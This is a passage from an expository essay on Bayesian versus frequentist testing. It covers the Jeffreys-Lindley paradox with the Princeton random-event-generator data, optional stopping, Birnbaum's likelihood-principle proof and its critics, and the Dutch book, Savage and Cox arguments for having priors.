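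A bit counted as a hit if it went in the intended direction. There were 52,263,471 hits, 18,471 more than half, for a hit rate of 50.018%. The z-score was 3.61, and the two-sided p-value was 0.0003. Later accounts often call the hits "ones" and mention only one person.

In *Bayesian Analysis of Random Event Generator Data* (1990), the astronomer William Jefferys argued that such a small p-value may still not be credible evidence of an anomaly. York Dobyns replied for the Princeton laboratory in *On the Bayesian Analysis of REG Data* (1992), arguing that the Bayesian result depended on an unreasonable prior. The statistician Luis Pericchi later brought the example to a wider audience, crediting it to José Bernardo. Cook described Pericchi's talk in a blog post and calculated a Bayes factor of 18.7 in favour of the null. The table shows how much this Bayes factor depends on the prior.

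| Prior on the hit rate if people can influence the bits | Bayes factor |
|---|---|
| Any rate from 0 to 1, with more weight near 0 and 1 (Cook) | 18.7 in favour of no influence |
| Any rate from 0 to 1, all equally probable (Dobyns) | 12 in favour of no influence |
| Bell curve, mostly between 0.49 and 0.51 (a reader of Cook's post) | 6.7 in favour of influence |
| Between 0.5 and 0.50024, all equally probable (Dobyns) | 316 in favour of influence |
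| Exactly the observed rate (Dobyns) | 685 in favour of influence |

The first two priors were meant to express ignorance, but they make a hit rate above 60% or below 40% quite likely. Dobyns answered that nobody would still be arguing about an effect that large. This is a good objection to the factors of 12 and 19. But the factors of 316 and 685 are too large, because their priors fit the data so closely that nobody could have chosen them in advance. The bell curve is a more reasonable choice, though its author also knew the result.

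Dobyns also compared the two methods' error rates. If the true hit rate is 0.5002 and the experiment has 150 million bits, a significance test at the 0.01 level would miss the effect 1% of the time. A Bayesian who gave all hit rates equal prior probability (a flat prior) and took any Bayes factor above 1 as support for the null would miss it 27% of the time. However, this Bayesian would raise a false alarm in only about 0.002% of experiments with no effect, compared with 1% for the significance test. The comparison therefore shows that a flat prior is a poor choice for detecting tiny effects, but it doesn't show that significance tests are better in general, because part of the difference comes from the Bayesian rule being stricter.

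As with Bem's experiments, a reader with a low enough prior would still think luck or a hidden error more likely than psychic influence. Dobyns calculated that a steady bias in the machine could explain less than 1% of the excess, because the volunteers aimed high about as often as they aimed low. His calculation doesn't rule out errors connected with the volunteers' intentions.

The results also depended heavily on one volunteer, who contributed about a fifth of the trials and more than half of the excess hits. Removing this person's trials from the figures that Jahn and colleagues published gives a z-score of about 1.8 and a two-sided p-value of 0.07. Choosing whom to leave out after seeing the results biases the test against the hypothesis, but the calculation shows that the effect was not spread evenly across the group.

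### Lovric's reversal

The two accounts can disagree about which hypothesis the data favour even when the sample isn't huge. Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes factor reversal paradox*, proved that for every significant result in the normal example, some values of τ make the Bayes factor favour the alternative and others make it favour the null. This follows from the formula above. When τ is zero, the two hypotheses are identical, so the Bayes factor is 1. If z is greater than 1, the Bayes factor in favour of the null falls as τ grows until nτ² = z² − 1, then rises without limit. It therefore passes 1 again, at what Lovric calls the flip point. Writing k for nτ², the flip point is where (1 + k) ln(1 + k) = z²k.

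With z = 2 and n = 50, the Bayes factor (null over alternative) switches from favouring the alternative to favouring the null at τ = 0.99. An analyst who chooses τ = 0.8 gets 0.83, which slightly favours the alternative, while one who chooses τ = 1.5 gets 1.47, which slightly favours the null. Lovric concludes that the Bayes factor is not a summary of the data alone, and that a change in the direction of the evidence is more troubling than a change in its strength.

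The first conclusion is right, but the second overstates the importance of which side of 1 a Bayes factor falls on. Both Bayes factors are close to 1, and an analyst who began with even odds would give the null a probability of either 45% or 59%. Neither analyst should claim to have learned much. As in the dispute over Bem's experiments, the two analysts also test different alternatives. Half of the prior probability is on effects larger than 0.54 standard deviations when τ = 0.8, and larger than 1.01 when τ = 1.5.

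How wide the prior must be to cause a reversal depends on the z-score and the sample size:

| Z-score | Flip point, n = 50 | Flip point, n = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.96 | τ = 0.91 | τ = 0.09 |
| 2.5 | τ = 3.2 | τ = 0.32 |
| 3 | τ = 12.7 | τ = 1.27 |

In a study of fifty people, a z-score of 3 favours the null only if the analyst expected effects of around a dozen standard deviations, which would be absurd in most fields. With 5,000 people, a common default prior could make a z-score of 2.5 favour the null. Lovric's large-sample example is therefore more worrying than his small-sample one. With n = 5,000 and z = 1.96, the Bayes factor in favour of the null is 0.62 when τ = 0.05 and 20.7 when τ = 2.

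A trial of this size has 80% power to detect an effect of only 0.04 standard deviations, so investigators who needed 5,000 patients probably expected a small effect. For them, τ = 0.05 would be far more sensible than τ = 2, although Lovric calls the narrower prior unusually sceptical.

### Stricter thresholds or narrower priors

One response to the paradox is to demand a smaller p-value from a larger study. *A New Look at Bayesian Testing* (2026) shows that the z-score threshold with the lowest overall risk of error grows roughly as √(log n), so a fixed threshold eventually becomes too lenient. In the normal example with τ = 1, the Bayes factor equals 1 at these thresholds:

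| Sample size | Z-score | P-value |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.0 | 0.045 |
| 5,000 | 2.9 | 0.0035 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.7 | 0.0002 |

A frequentist can also defend stricter thresholds. With 5,000 measurements and a true effect of 0.1 standard deviations, a test at the 0.05 level almost never misses the effect. Lowering the level to 0.0035 removes more than nine in ten false alarms, and the test still misses the effect in only about 2 of 100,000 studies. Robert points out that Neyman and Pearson's approach suggests reducing both kinds of error as the sample grows, but that neither their theory nor Fisher's gives a rule for lowering the threshold.

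Another possibility is to let the prior depend on the sample size. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) constructs priors that express complete indifference to the sample size, and shows that the Bayes factor then no longer depends on n. In the formula above, n and τ appear only in the product nτ², so making τ shrink in proportion to 1/√n also removes the dependence on n. But collecting more data doesn't make the true effect smaller. Such a prior makes sense only if the sample size is informative about the effect, for example because the investigators planned a large study to look for a small effect.

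Robert thinks the paradox is mainly a warning against vague priors. The sample size n and prior variance τ² appear in the Bayes factor only as a product, so widening the prior has the same effect as enlarging the sample at a fixed z-score. With an infinitely wide prior, the Bayes factor would favor the null whatever the data. Robert finds this coherent, because someone with no idea what the alternative predicts has no reason to choose it over a definite value. He concludes that analysts need a realistic prior under the alternative, and notes that people may see this as a strength or a weakness of Bayesian testing.

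He also objects to holding the z-score fixed while the sample grows. If the null is false, the z-score tends to rise with √n, so the p-value and the Bayes factor eventually both lead to rejecting the null, whatever the size of the effect. For a true effect of 0.05 standard deviations, the expected z-score is 0.35 with 50 measurements, 3.5 with 5,000 and 50 with a million. This eventual agreement doesn't help a reader interpret a single large study with a z-score of 2.

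By 2022 Robert had become more pessimistic about Bayes factors. In *50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses*, he repeats that the threshold can't stay at a constant multiple of the standard error, but he prefers to combine the competing models in a mixture and estimate the weight of each.

### Asking how large the effect is

The econometrician Aris Spanos argued in 2013 that it is not paradoxical for a large study to reject a null hypothesis that is almost true, because a sensitive test should detect tiny effects. He considers it a mistake to treat the rejection as evidence of a substantial effect, and thinks Bayesians make the opposite mistake when they treat a large Bayes factor as evidence for the null. To find out how large an effect the data support, he recommends using Mayo's measure of severity, the probability that a test would have given a result less favourable to a claim if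 the claim were false.

In the normal example with z = 1.96, the claim that the true mean exceeds 0.096 has a severity of 0.9 with 50 measurements. With a million measurements, only the much weaker claim that it exceeds 0.0007 has a severity of 0.9. For the Princeton data, the corresponding claim is that the hit rate exceeds 50.011%. These calculations don't require a prior, and they show that a significant result in a huge sample may be good evidence of only a tiny effect.

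Robert objects that the user still has to choose a severity threshold and decide which effects are large enough to matter, and so makes an unstated judgement about how serious errors would be. This objection applies to most ways of turning data into decisions, including Robert's own. Robert also criticises Spanos for suggesting a significance level of 0.003 in an example where the p-value was 0.0027. That criticism is fair, because a threshold so close to the result may have been chosen to fit it.

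Severity doesn't settle whether the null is exactly true, and sometimes that is the important question. Wijayatunga (2025), in *Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, treats the paradox as a conflict between statistical and practical significance. He suggests counting any hit rate between 0.4995 and 0.5005 as equal to 0.5. The 99% confidence interval for the Princeton data runs from 0.50005 to 0.50030, so he would accept the null. This would be sensible for someone checking a coin before a football match. But if people could shift even one random bit in 10,000 with their minds, it would be an extraordinary discovery.

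In *Integrated Objective Bayesian Estimation and Hypothesis Testing* (2010), Bernardo treats a test as a decision about whether to use the null in place of the full model, rather than as a test of whether the null is true. The loss from using the null increases smoothly with its distance from the full model, so the analyst can use the same prior as for estimation. *The Renegade Subjectivist* (Jan Sprenger, 2012) presents this as an attempt to reconcile subjective Bayesian ideas with the need for objective scientific inference. Sprenger later proposed a similar measure, the expected logarithm of the likelihood ratio against the null, averaged over the posterior. Robert likes that this doesn't require a belief in the null, but notes that the theory provides no threshold for rejecting it.

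For a normal mean with a flat prior, the expected log ratio is (1 + z²)/2 if the analyst wants to predict a new sample as large as the first. A z-score of 1.96 gives 2.4 whatever the sample size, so the paradox disappears. The Princeton data give 7.0, equivalent to a likelihood ratio of about 1,100 against the null. But if the analyst only wants to predict the next bit, the expected log ratio is 7.0 divided by 104,490,000, so using the null makes the prediction practically no worse.

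## Should evidence depend on when the experimenter meant to stop?

In most of the examples so far, the amount of data was fixed in advance. Real experiments often end for other reasons, such as a lack of money or a result that already looks clear. The stopping rule determines when data collection ends. P-values depend on it, but Bayes factors usually don't.

Lindley, in *The Analysis of Experimental Data*, gives the example of a tea taster who gets five pairs of cups right and then one wrong. If the experimenter planned to use six pairs, the p-value is the probability of making at most one mistake by guessing, which is 7/64, or 0.109. If the plan was to stop at the first mistake, the p-value is the probability of getting the first five pairs right by guessing, which is 1/32, or 0.031. The same six answers are therefore significant at the 0.05 level only under the second plan. Lindley also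 asks what the p-value would be if the taster had stopped because she had to go to a meeting.

For a taster with hit rate P, the probability of exactly one mistake in six pairs is 6P⁵(1 − P), and the probability that the first mistake comes on the sixth pair is P⁵(1 − P). The factor of 6 is the same for every hit rate, so it cancels out of any Bayes factor. Lindley gave guessing a prior probability of 0.8 and spread the rest over hit rates above 1/2. The taster's answers lower the probability of guessing to about 0.6 under either plan. Any Bayesian whose prior doesn't depend on the plan will reach the same conclusion in both cases.

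### Three principles of evidence

Lindley found it absurd that the plan should matter, but many frequentists don't, so an argument against them needs premises they accept. In 1962 the American statistician Allan Birnbaum tried to supply such an argument with a proof that derived one principle from two others.

The sufficiency principle holds that two results of an experiment are equivalent evidence about a parameter if they have the same value of a sufficient statistic. A statistic is sufficient if, once we know its value, the other details of the data have the same probabilities whatever the parameter is. In a test with six planned pairs, for example, the number of right answers is sufficient, because if there is one mistake, it is equally likely to be on any of the six pairs, whatever the hit rate.

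According to the **conditionality principle**, if a random process unrelated to the parameter decides which experiment to run, the result is the same evidence as if the chosen experiment had been the only one available. The standard example comes from the British statistician David Cox. *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle* (Mayo, 2014) describes a version in which a fair coin chooses between two measuring instruments, with standard errors of 1 and 1,000. Suppose the coin picks the imprecise instrument and it reads 1,700, where the null value is zero. The z-score is 1.7 and the two-sided p-value is 0.089. But the precise instrument would almost never give such a reading under the null, so averaging over the two instruments halves the p-value to 0.045. Cox thought the unused instrument was irrelevant once we know which one made the measurement. Most statisticians agree,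 although Neyman and Pearson's theory allows the experimenter to choose the procedure that works best on average over both.

According to the **likelihood principle**, two results with proportional likelihoods for the same parameter are equivalent evidence about it, even if they come from different experiments. The principle applies once a statistical model is assumed, so it doesn't forbid checking whether the model fits. It implies that the p-values 0.109 and 0.031 can't both measure the evidence in Lindley's example.

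### Birnbaum's proof

Birnbaum's argument works for any two results with proportional likelihoods. With Lindley's two plans, it goes as follows:

1. Imagine that a fair coin decides between the plans. Heads means six pairs, and tails means stopping at the first mistake. The result "heads, five right out of six" has probability 3P⁵(1 − P), and "tails, first mistake on the sixth pair" has probability ½P⁵(1 − P).
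2. Define a statistic that gives these two results the same label and keeps all other results separate. Given the shared label, the probability that the coin landed heads is 3/3.5, or 6/7, whatever the taster's hit rate. The coin therefore adds no information about the hit rate, and the statistic is sufficient. By the sufficiency principle, the two results are equivalent evidence within the coin-toss experiment.
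3. By the conditionality principle, the heads result is equivalent to five right out of six in an experiment that was always going to use six pairs. The tails result is equivalent to a first mistake on the sixth pair in an experiment that was always going to stop at the first mistake.
4. The two results are therefore equivalent evidence even if nobody tosses a coin.

The likelihood principle also implies the other two, so Birnbaum had shown that accepting it is the same as accepting both. This was awkward for frequentists, who generally liked those two principles but used methods that violate the likelihood principle. Birnbaum himself came to reject it because it offered no way to control the probability of misleading interpretations. In 1975 he blamed his "unqualified equivalence formulation of conditionality" for leading him to "the monster of the likelihood axiom".

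### Objections to the proof

Mayo argues that the proof requires analysing the same data in two incompatible ways. In the coin-toss experiment, the p-value averaged over both plans is 0.070, whichever way the coin lands. Under the conditionality principle, the experimenter should discard this average and report 0.109 after heads or 0.031 after tails. On her reading, the principle doesn't make the average equal to either figure. Because step 2 relies on the coin-toss experiment and step 3 sets it aside, she concludes that a frequentist can accept both principles and still reject the likelihood principle.

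Dawid (2014), in *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"*, replied that Mayo's conditionality principle is not Birnbaum's. Peña and Berger (2017), in *A note on recent criticisms to Birnbaum's theorem*, also defended Birnbaum's proof, but argued that it is Mayo's sufficiency principle that differs from his.

A frequentist who reports 0.070 however the coin lands violates Birnbaum's conditionality principle, because the same result would get 0.109 or 0.031 without the coin. Reporting 0.109 after heads and 0.031 after tails violates his sufficiency principle, because the two results have the same value of a sufficient statistic. Mayo avoids the conflict by applying sufficiency only within whichever experiment the frequentist has decided to use. Her position is coherent, but it doesn't refute Birnbaum's theorem because it uses weaker principles than his.

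Other critics accept the logic but restrict the premises. In 1970 the statistician James Durbin proposed conditioning only on information that remains after the data are reduced as far as sufficiency allows. According to a separate *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"* (2014), Birnbaum's proof fails under this restriction. The shared label in step 2 omits the result of the coin toss, so step 3 can't condition on it. Oddly, the restriction lets an experimenter disregard the unused option when the coin chooses between Cox's instruments, but not when it chooses between Lindley's plans.

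Evans (2013), in *What does the proof of Birnbaum's theorem prove?*, argued that the theorem omits a key hypothesis. Once he added it, sufficiency became irrelevant, and the theorem depended on a flaw in conditionality that made the theorem "almost vacuous". The flaw is that the strong form of conditionality applies to any part of the data whose distribution doesn't depend on the parameter, and one experiment can have several such parts.

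*Birnbaum's principles in Venn diagrams* (Lincovil Curivil and Patriota, 2026) gives an example with two yes-or-no measurements. Each measurement has a 50% chance of being yes under both hypotheses, but the two agree 20% of the time under one hypothesis and 60% under the other. An analyst could condition on either measurement, and each choice gives a different experiment. If conditioning never changes the evidence, both experiments must be equivalent to the original and therefore to each other. A chain of such steps can connect results that no single act of conditioning connects.

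Lincovil Curivil and Patriota proved, and checked in the proof assistant Lean, that four such steps are enough to connect any two results with proportional likelihoods if there are finitely many possible outcomes and parameter values. The strong form of conditionality therefore implies the likelihood principle without sufficiency. They also showed that a standard kind of p-value satisfies sufficiency but violates conditionality. The remaining dispute is whether conditioning should leave the evidence exactly the same, as Birnbaum assumed, or replace a worse assessment with a better one. In the second case, conditioning works in only one direction, so the steps no longer connect the two results.

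### Gandenberger's proof

In *A New Proof of the Likelihood Principle*, the philosopher Greg Gandenberger gives a second proof, designed to withstand restrictions like Durbin's. It applies conditionality only where a real random process chooses the experiment. In his example, two colleagues measure identical samples with equally precise thermometers and get the same reading. One owns his thermometer, and the other won the use of hers in a coin toss that would have left her with a much less precise one if she had lost. It would be strange if only the owner's result were significant, and stranger still if it stopped being significant when we learned that he had won his thermometer in a bet ten years ago.

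Gandenberger's other premise concerns experiments that could be run in one stage or two. Suppose we know that the red regions of a spinner cover half of it, but not how large each region is. We could spin it once. Or we could toss a fair coin to choose between two smaller spinners, one with only the red regions and one with only the others, in the same proportions as before, and then spin the chosen one. Every region has the same overall probability either way, so Gandenberger holds that a given result provides the same evidence about the sizes of the regions.

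For any experimental result, he then constructs an imaginary one-stage experiment whose outcomes form a table. The outcome that corresponds to the result is in a row and a column that each have a total probability of 1/2. Choosing the row first recreates the original experiment. Choosing the column first leaves a biased coin that lands heads with the probability of the original result. So the result and heads on that coin are equivalent evidence. If another result has a proportional likelihood, a similar table connects it to the same coin, which gives the likelihood principle.

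The proof implies that p-values don't measure evidence, but Gandenberger doesn't conclude that people should stop using frequentist methods. Neyman and Pearson defended their tests as rules with good long-run performance, and someone who wants such a rule can use it while accepting the likelihood principle as an account of evidence. The proof is a problem for those who, like Fisher, treat the p-value as a measure of evidence. To keep that view, they would have to reject one of the proof's two premises, and the thermometer example makes conditionality hard to give up.

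### Repeated looks at the data

Frequentists also have a strong argument, because ignoring the stopping rule can produce many false alarms. Suppose a researcher tests normally distributed data after each new batch of equal size and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05. The table shows how often this gives a false alarm when the null hypothesis is true. The last column gives the stricter threshold that, used at every look, would keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%.

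| Maximum number of looks | Chance of a false alarm | Threshold needed at each look |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.029 |
| 5 | 14% | 0.016 |
| 10 | 19% | 0.011 |
| 20 | 25% | 0.0075 |

The chance is 37% with 100 looks and 53% with 1,000. With no limit on the number of looks, the researcher is certain to get a p-value below 0.05 eventually. Suppose the researcher looks only when the sample has grown a hundredfold since the last look. The old data are then just 1% of the total, so each look has a nearly independent 5% chance of a false alarm, and one must eventually occur. The same reasoning applies to any threshold above zero, although the wait may be extremely long.

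Mayo considers a researcher who samples until the mean is 1.96 standard errors from zero and happens to stop at 169 observations. A study that planned 169 observations and got the same mean would have a proportional likelihood, so the likelihood principle implies that the two studies provide the same evidence against a mean of zero. But only the second study could have ended without reaching 1.96, and Mayo thinks this difference is relevant to the evidence. Cox thought the example was enough to refute the likelihood principle. Berger and the statistician Robert Wolpert accept that the researcher can guarantee a significant result, but they see this as a flaw in the significance test.

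### Savage and Armitage in 1959

Statisticians argued about this at the London seminar where Savage gave his lecture on subjective probability. Savage's example was an experimenter who stops after finding six red-eyed flies in a sample of 100, because this seems enough to overthrow a theory that about 1% of flies have red eyes. Savage said that the decision to stop doesn't change the evidence. A persistent experimenter can reach any significance level, but in his view this proves only that significance levels are a poor guide to evidence.

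The medical statistician Peter Armitage disagreed. Savage and colleagues record his warning that people will be misled if they don't know the experimenter's rule for stopping. He also asked whether Bayesians had the same problem. If a mean two standard errors from zero puts zero in the tail of the posterior distribution, he argued, then surely an experimenter who continues for long enough can push zero as far into the tail as they like.

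Savage answered that an experimenter cannot be sure that continued sampling will eventually justify an unjustifiable conclusion, just as nobody can build a perpetual-motion machine. He imagined an urn with either three red balls and one black, or three black and one red. An experimenter draws balls with replacement, hoping to reach a Bayes factor of at least 10 in favour of mostly red. Each red ball multiplies the factor by 3 and each black ball divides it by 3, so the experimenter needs to draw three more reds than blacks, which gives a factor of 27. If the urn is mostly black, the chance of ever reaching that lead is 1/27.

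Savage considered Armitage's case for someone with a broad, smooth prior for the mean. If the mean is negative, an experimenter has at most a one in ten chance of ever multiplying this person's odds on a positive mean by ten. This figure is an average over the negative values that the prior allows, and Savage admitted that if the mean is only very slightly negative, a determined experimenter is almost sure to succeed. He said this was no objection, because someone with such a prior was already very confident that the mean was not so close to zero.

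Armitage is right that if the mean is exactly zero, continued sampling is certain to push zero arbitrarily far into the tail of the posterior, even with a smooth prior. Savage's reply works for people who find a mean of exactly zero incredible. Anyone who takes that value seriously needs a prior that places a lump of probability on it instead.

Cox objected instead that such priors change the question. If the data put the mean at zero or in a narrow band beside it, a prior that gives the band very little probability partly settles the answer in advance. Savage replied that this only shows the prior described someone's opinion badly. He didn't think it justified a method that no prior could reproduce.

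The British statistician George Barnard had persuaded Savage that stopping rules were irrelevant, but by 1959 he had become more cautious himself. He still thought them irrelevant for choosing between specified hypotheses, but he thought they mattered when checking whether data agree with a single hypothesis and nobody has specified an alternative. If someone intended to keep testing for extrasensory perception until the result reached a significance level of one in ten thousand, Barnard would look at how long it took. Savage said he had thought the idea that stopping rules were irrelevant scandalous when Barnard told him about it in 1952, but could now "scarcely believe that some people resist an idea so patently right".

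### How often can a Bayes factor mislead?

Savage's answer, in general form, is that if a point null is true, the chance that the Bayes factor against it ever reaches k is at most 1/k, however long the experimenter keeps collecting data. For example, the chance of it ever reaching 20 is at most 5%.

Suppose an experimenter stops as soon as the Bayes factor against the null reaches k. Every sequence of data that triggers the stop is at least k times as probable under the alternative as under the null, so the total probability of stopping is also at least k times as high under the alternative. That probability cannot exceed 1, so the probability of stopping under the null is at most 1/k. The same bound underlies e-values, which keep their error guarantee under some kinds of early stopping.

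In the normal example with a prior standard deviation of 1, reaching a Bayes factor of 20 against the null requires a z-score of 3.0 with 10 measurements, 3.3 with 100 and 3.9 with 10,000. Because the required z-score rises, an experimenter can't count on reaching it just by collecting more data. A fixed p-value threshold offers no such protection unless the experimenter adjusts it for the number of times they check the data.

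The bound holds only if the analyst fixes the prior under the alternative in advance. An analyst who instead uses whichever effect size fits the data best at each look will get a ratio above 20 whenever the z-score passes 2.45, which is certain to happen eventually if the experimenter keeps collecting data. The bound also covers only false evidence against a true point null. It doesn't limit how often an experimenter can find strong evidence for the null when there is a small real effect.

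This second problem is serious with default priors. The statisticians Rianne de Heide and Peter Grünwald have argued that Bayesian claims to be unaffected by optional stopping are weaker for such priors. If half of all nulls are true and real effects follow the prior, at least 91% of the nulls favoured by a Bayes factor of 10 or more will be true, whatever the stopping rule. But real effects may not follow a default prior, in which case the 91% figure may not hold.

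Suppose the default prior is again a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, but every real effect is 0.1. After 200 measurements, the Bayes factor favours the null by a factor of at least 10 in 60% of experiments with no effect and in 27% of experiments with a real one. If half of the nulls tested are true, only 69% of the nulls that get this much support are true. An experimenter who can check repeatedly and stop when the result suits them has more chances to get this much support for the null when the effect is real.

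Some default priors also depend on the experimental plan. Jeffreys proposed a rule that derives the prior from the probabilities of all the results an experiment could give. For Lindley's taster, if we allow any hit rate from 0 to 1, this rule gives an average posterior hit rate of 0.79 with six planned pairs and 0.85 with a plan to stop at the first mistake. Bayesians who use such priors violate the likelihood principle too, and Mayo quotes some who accept that they "have to live with" this. Bayesians like Savage, whose priors express an opinion about the taster, don't have this problem.

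Even for Savage, the reason for stopping can matter if it adds information that is not in the recorded data. He gave the example of children who enter a clinic at various times after the onset of a serious disease and are sometimes withdrawn by their parents. An analyst estimating how many survive for five years would like to ignore the reasons for entry and withdrawal, but Savage saw good reason to suspect that they were connected to the children's prospects. If parents tend to withdraw children who are getting worse, the withdrawals are evidence about survival, and a Bayesian has to include them in the likelihood.

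## Why do Bayesians hold that sound inference needs a prior?

Savage could ignore the stopping rule because he combined the likelihood with a prior. A frequentist can answer that nobody is obliged to have a prior. Bayesians offer several arguments that anyone who reasons or decides consistently must have a prior, or at least behave as if they did.

### The Dutch book argument

A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose someone has a degree of belief of 0.6 that the tea taster is guessing and 0.6 that the taster is not. They should then be willing to pay 60 cents for each of two tickets, one worth $1 if the taster is guessing and the other worth $1 if not. A bookmaker who sells them both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out $1. If both degrees of belief were 0.4, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from them for 80 cents and collect $1.

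The British philosopher Frank Ramsey mentioned the idea in passing in 1926, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed it independently. In outline, the argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* is:

1. Someone who believes a claim to degree q should accept q dollars as a fair price, for buying or selling, for a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true.
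2. If their degrees of belief break the rules of probability, some set of bets at those prices is certain to lose them money.
3. It is irrational to be open to a certain loss.
4. Degrees of belief should therefore obey the rules of probability.

Two mathematicians also proved the converse in 1955. If the prices obey the rules, no finite set of bets can guarantee a loss.

A related argument says that people should plan to update by Bayes' theorem, and it applies to anyone who reads a p-value backwards. Suppose a researcher gives a null hypothesis a probability of 90% before a test with a significance level of 0.05 and a power of 0.8. By the researcher's own figures, a significant result has a 12.5% chance, and would leave the null with a probability of 36%. But the researcher plans to treat the null as only 5% probable after a significant result. A bookmaker who knows this can offer three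 bets, each at a price the researcher considers fair at the time:

| Bet | Result if the test is not significant | Result if the test is significant |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher pays $36 for a ticket worth $100 if the null is true, refunded if the test is not significant | $0 | −$36, plus $100 if the null is true |
| Researcher pays $3.88 for a ticket worth $31 if the test is significant | −$3.88 | +$27.12 |
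| After a significant result, researcher sells for $5 a ticket worth $100 if the null is true | No bet | +$5, minus $100 if the null is true |
| Total | −$3.88 | −$3.88 |

Nobody has to bet, and the philosopher Alan Hájek points out that a generous bookmaker could take the other side of each bet and guarantee the researcher a profit. Two bets can also be acceptable separately but not together. Someone with $4 who needs $2 for the bus might risk $2 on either bet, but not on both.

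The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the argument reveals a defect in how a person values bets, if their degrees of belief determine those values. Ramsey's main complaint was that such a person's choices would depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered him". This is a good reason to keep one's probabilities consistent, but it doesn't show that a scientist must have a probability for every hypothesis. The researcher in the table loses money by having a 90% prior and then ignoring it. A frequentist who never gave the null a probability would have no price for the first or third bet.

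Consistency doesn't make beliefs accurate either. Someone who is 99% sure that the drunk friend is clairvoyant and updates perfectly is safe from a Dutch book, but will probably lose money to anyone who bets against it. On the subjective view, people are "free to believe as they see fit" within the probability rules, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on statistics.

### Savage's axioms

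The Dutch book argument assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same. Savage avoided this assumption by starting from preferences between acts, and deriving both probabilities and values from them. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, explain his seven axioms using bets on a horse race. Four of them do much of the work:

- A person can rank any two bets, and the rankings are consistent. If they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C.
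- If two bets pay the same when Horse C wins, the size of that shared payoff doesn't affect the choice between them. Savage called this the sure-thing principle.
- Someone who would rather bet on Horse B than on Horse A for a prize of $100 would also do so for a prize of $200.
- The possibilities can be divided so finely that changing the payoff on any one small part would not reverse a definite preference.

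A person who prefers to bet on Horse B thinks B is more likely to win than A. We can put a number on this belief by comparing the bet with a draw from 100 numbered tickets. If someone is indifferent between winning $100 if B wins and winning $100 if one of thirty chosen tickets is drawn, their probability for B is 0.3. Savage proved that anyone who satisfies all seven axioms chooses as if they had a single set of probabilities and were maximising expected value, measured on their own scale.

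The argument still holds if the horse race is already over, as long as the person doesn't know who won. So it also applies to a fixed but unknown fact, such as whether a drug works. Someone whose ranking of bets on that fact satisfies the axioms has a prior for it, even if they have never thought about having one. Lindley challenged non-Bayesians to name the axiom they reject.

Many people's choices violate the sure-thing principle. In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais presented a problem that is equivalent to choosing between these bets on a draw from 100 tickets:

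| Bet | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| II | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| III | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| IV | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Most people prefer I to II, because I's payoff is certain, and IV to III. But I and II pay the same on tickets 12–100, and so do III and IV. On the other eleven tickets, the choice between I and II is identical to the choice between III and IV, so the principle requires anyone who prefers I to prefer III as well. Savage first shared the common preferences, then switched from IV to III and said he had corrected an error. Pawitan and Lee note that the axioms gave him no reason to switch from IV to III rather than from I to II.

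A frequentist could answer Lindley by rejecting the first axiom, because people often have no definite preference between two bets on a scientific hypothesis. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972) admits a version of this difficulty. Savage's postulates imply that he could state his probability that the next president would be a Democrat to any number of decimal places, but he plainly could not. He described the theory as "a code of consistency" for the person using it, and complained that it doesn't tell people how to repair an inconsistency. Someone might think that all 32 sequences of five coin tosses are equally probable, and also that getting four or five heads is more probable than starting with two heads. The first belief makes these probabilities 6/32 and 8/32, so the person must give up one of the beliefs, but the axioms don't determine which.

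Some philosophers, including Meacham and Weisberg in *Rejecting Representationalism*, think the theorem can't justify probabilistic belief even for people who satisfy the axioms. One reason to agree is that the theorem describes choices, and someone can choose as if they had certain beliefs without having them. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, treats an expected-utility analysis as an argument by analogy between a decision and a gamble in a pure game of chance. The analogy is close for ten pairs of cups in random order but weaker for a new scientific theory, where nobody can list all the alternatives.

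### Cox's theorem

In 1946 the American physicist Richard Cox tried to derive the rules of probability without relying on bets or preferences. He assumed that a single number represents how plausible a claim is, given what we know, and that this number determines the plausibility of the claim's denial. He also assumed that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of A and the plausibility of B once we assume A. Finally, as CNRS's *Cox theorem* puts it, different correct ways of calculating a plausibility must agree. For example, we can work out the plausibility of "A and B and C" by combining either A and B first or B and C first. Requiring both to give the same answer largely forces the multiplication rule.

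Cox concluded that any such system is, in the words of *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (2017), "just probability theory in disguise", meaning that it differs only in scale. For example, someone who used the square of each probability would give heads and tails on a fair coin a plausibility of 0.25 each, and taking square roots would recover the usual 0.5.

The proof needs more than these conditions. In *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, Halpern examined several sets of assumptions that are sufficient and called them all "rather strong and, arguably, not natural". A typical assumption is that there are claims of almost every degree of plausibility, which needn't be true in a small problem with a few possible outcomes.

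Even using a single number to represent plausibility is open to dispute. Someone who knows that two chess players are evenly matched and someone who has never heard of either might both give the first player a probability of 1/2, despite knowing very different amounts. A system that used a range of probabilities could distinguish these two states of knowledge, and Cox's theorem doesn't apply to such a system. Savage called a set of probabilities a "tempting" way to represent unsure opinions. Cox's theorem is therefore a good argument against rival single-number scales of plausibility, but it doesn't give any hypothesis a starting value.

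### Wald's complete class theorems

The arguments so far are about beliefs, which frequentists can say are not their concern, but the mathematician Abraham Wald's results from the 1940s are about error rates, which do concern frequentists. A decision rule is inadmissible if another rule does at least as well whatever the truth is, and better in at least one case. In the ten-pair tea test, rejecting the hypothesis that the taster is guessing after at most one right answer is inadmissible, because rejecting it after nine or more gives the same false-alarm rate and detects real ability far more often.

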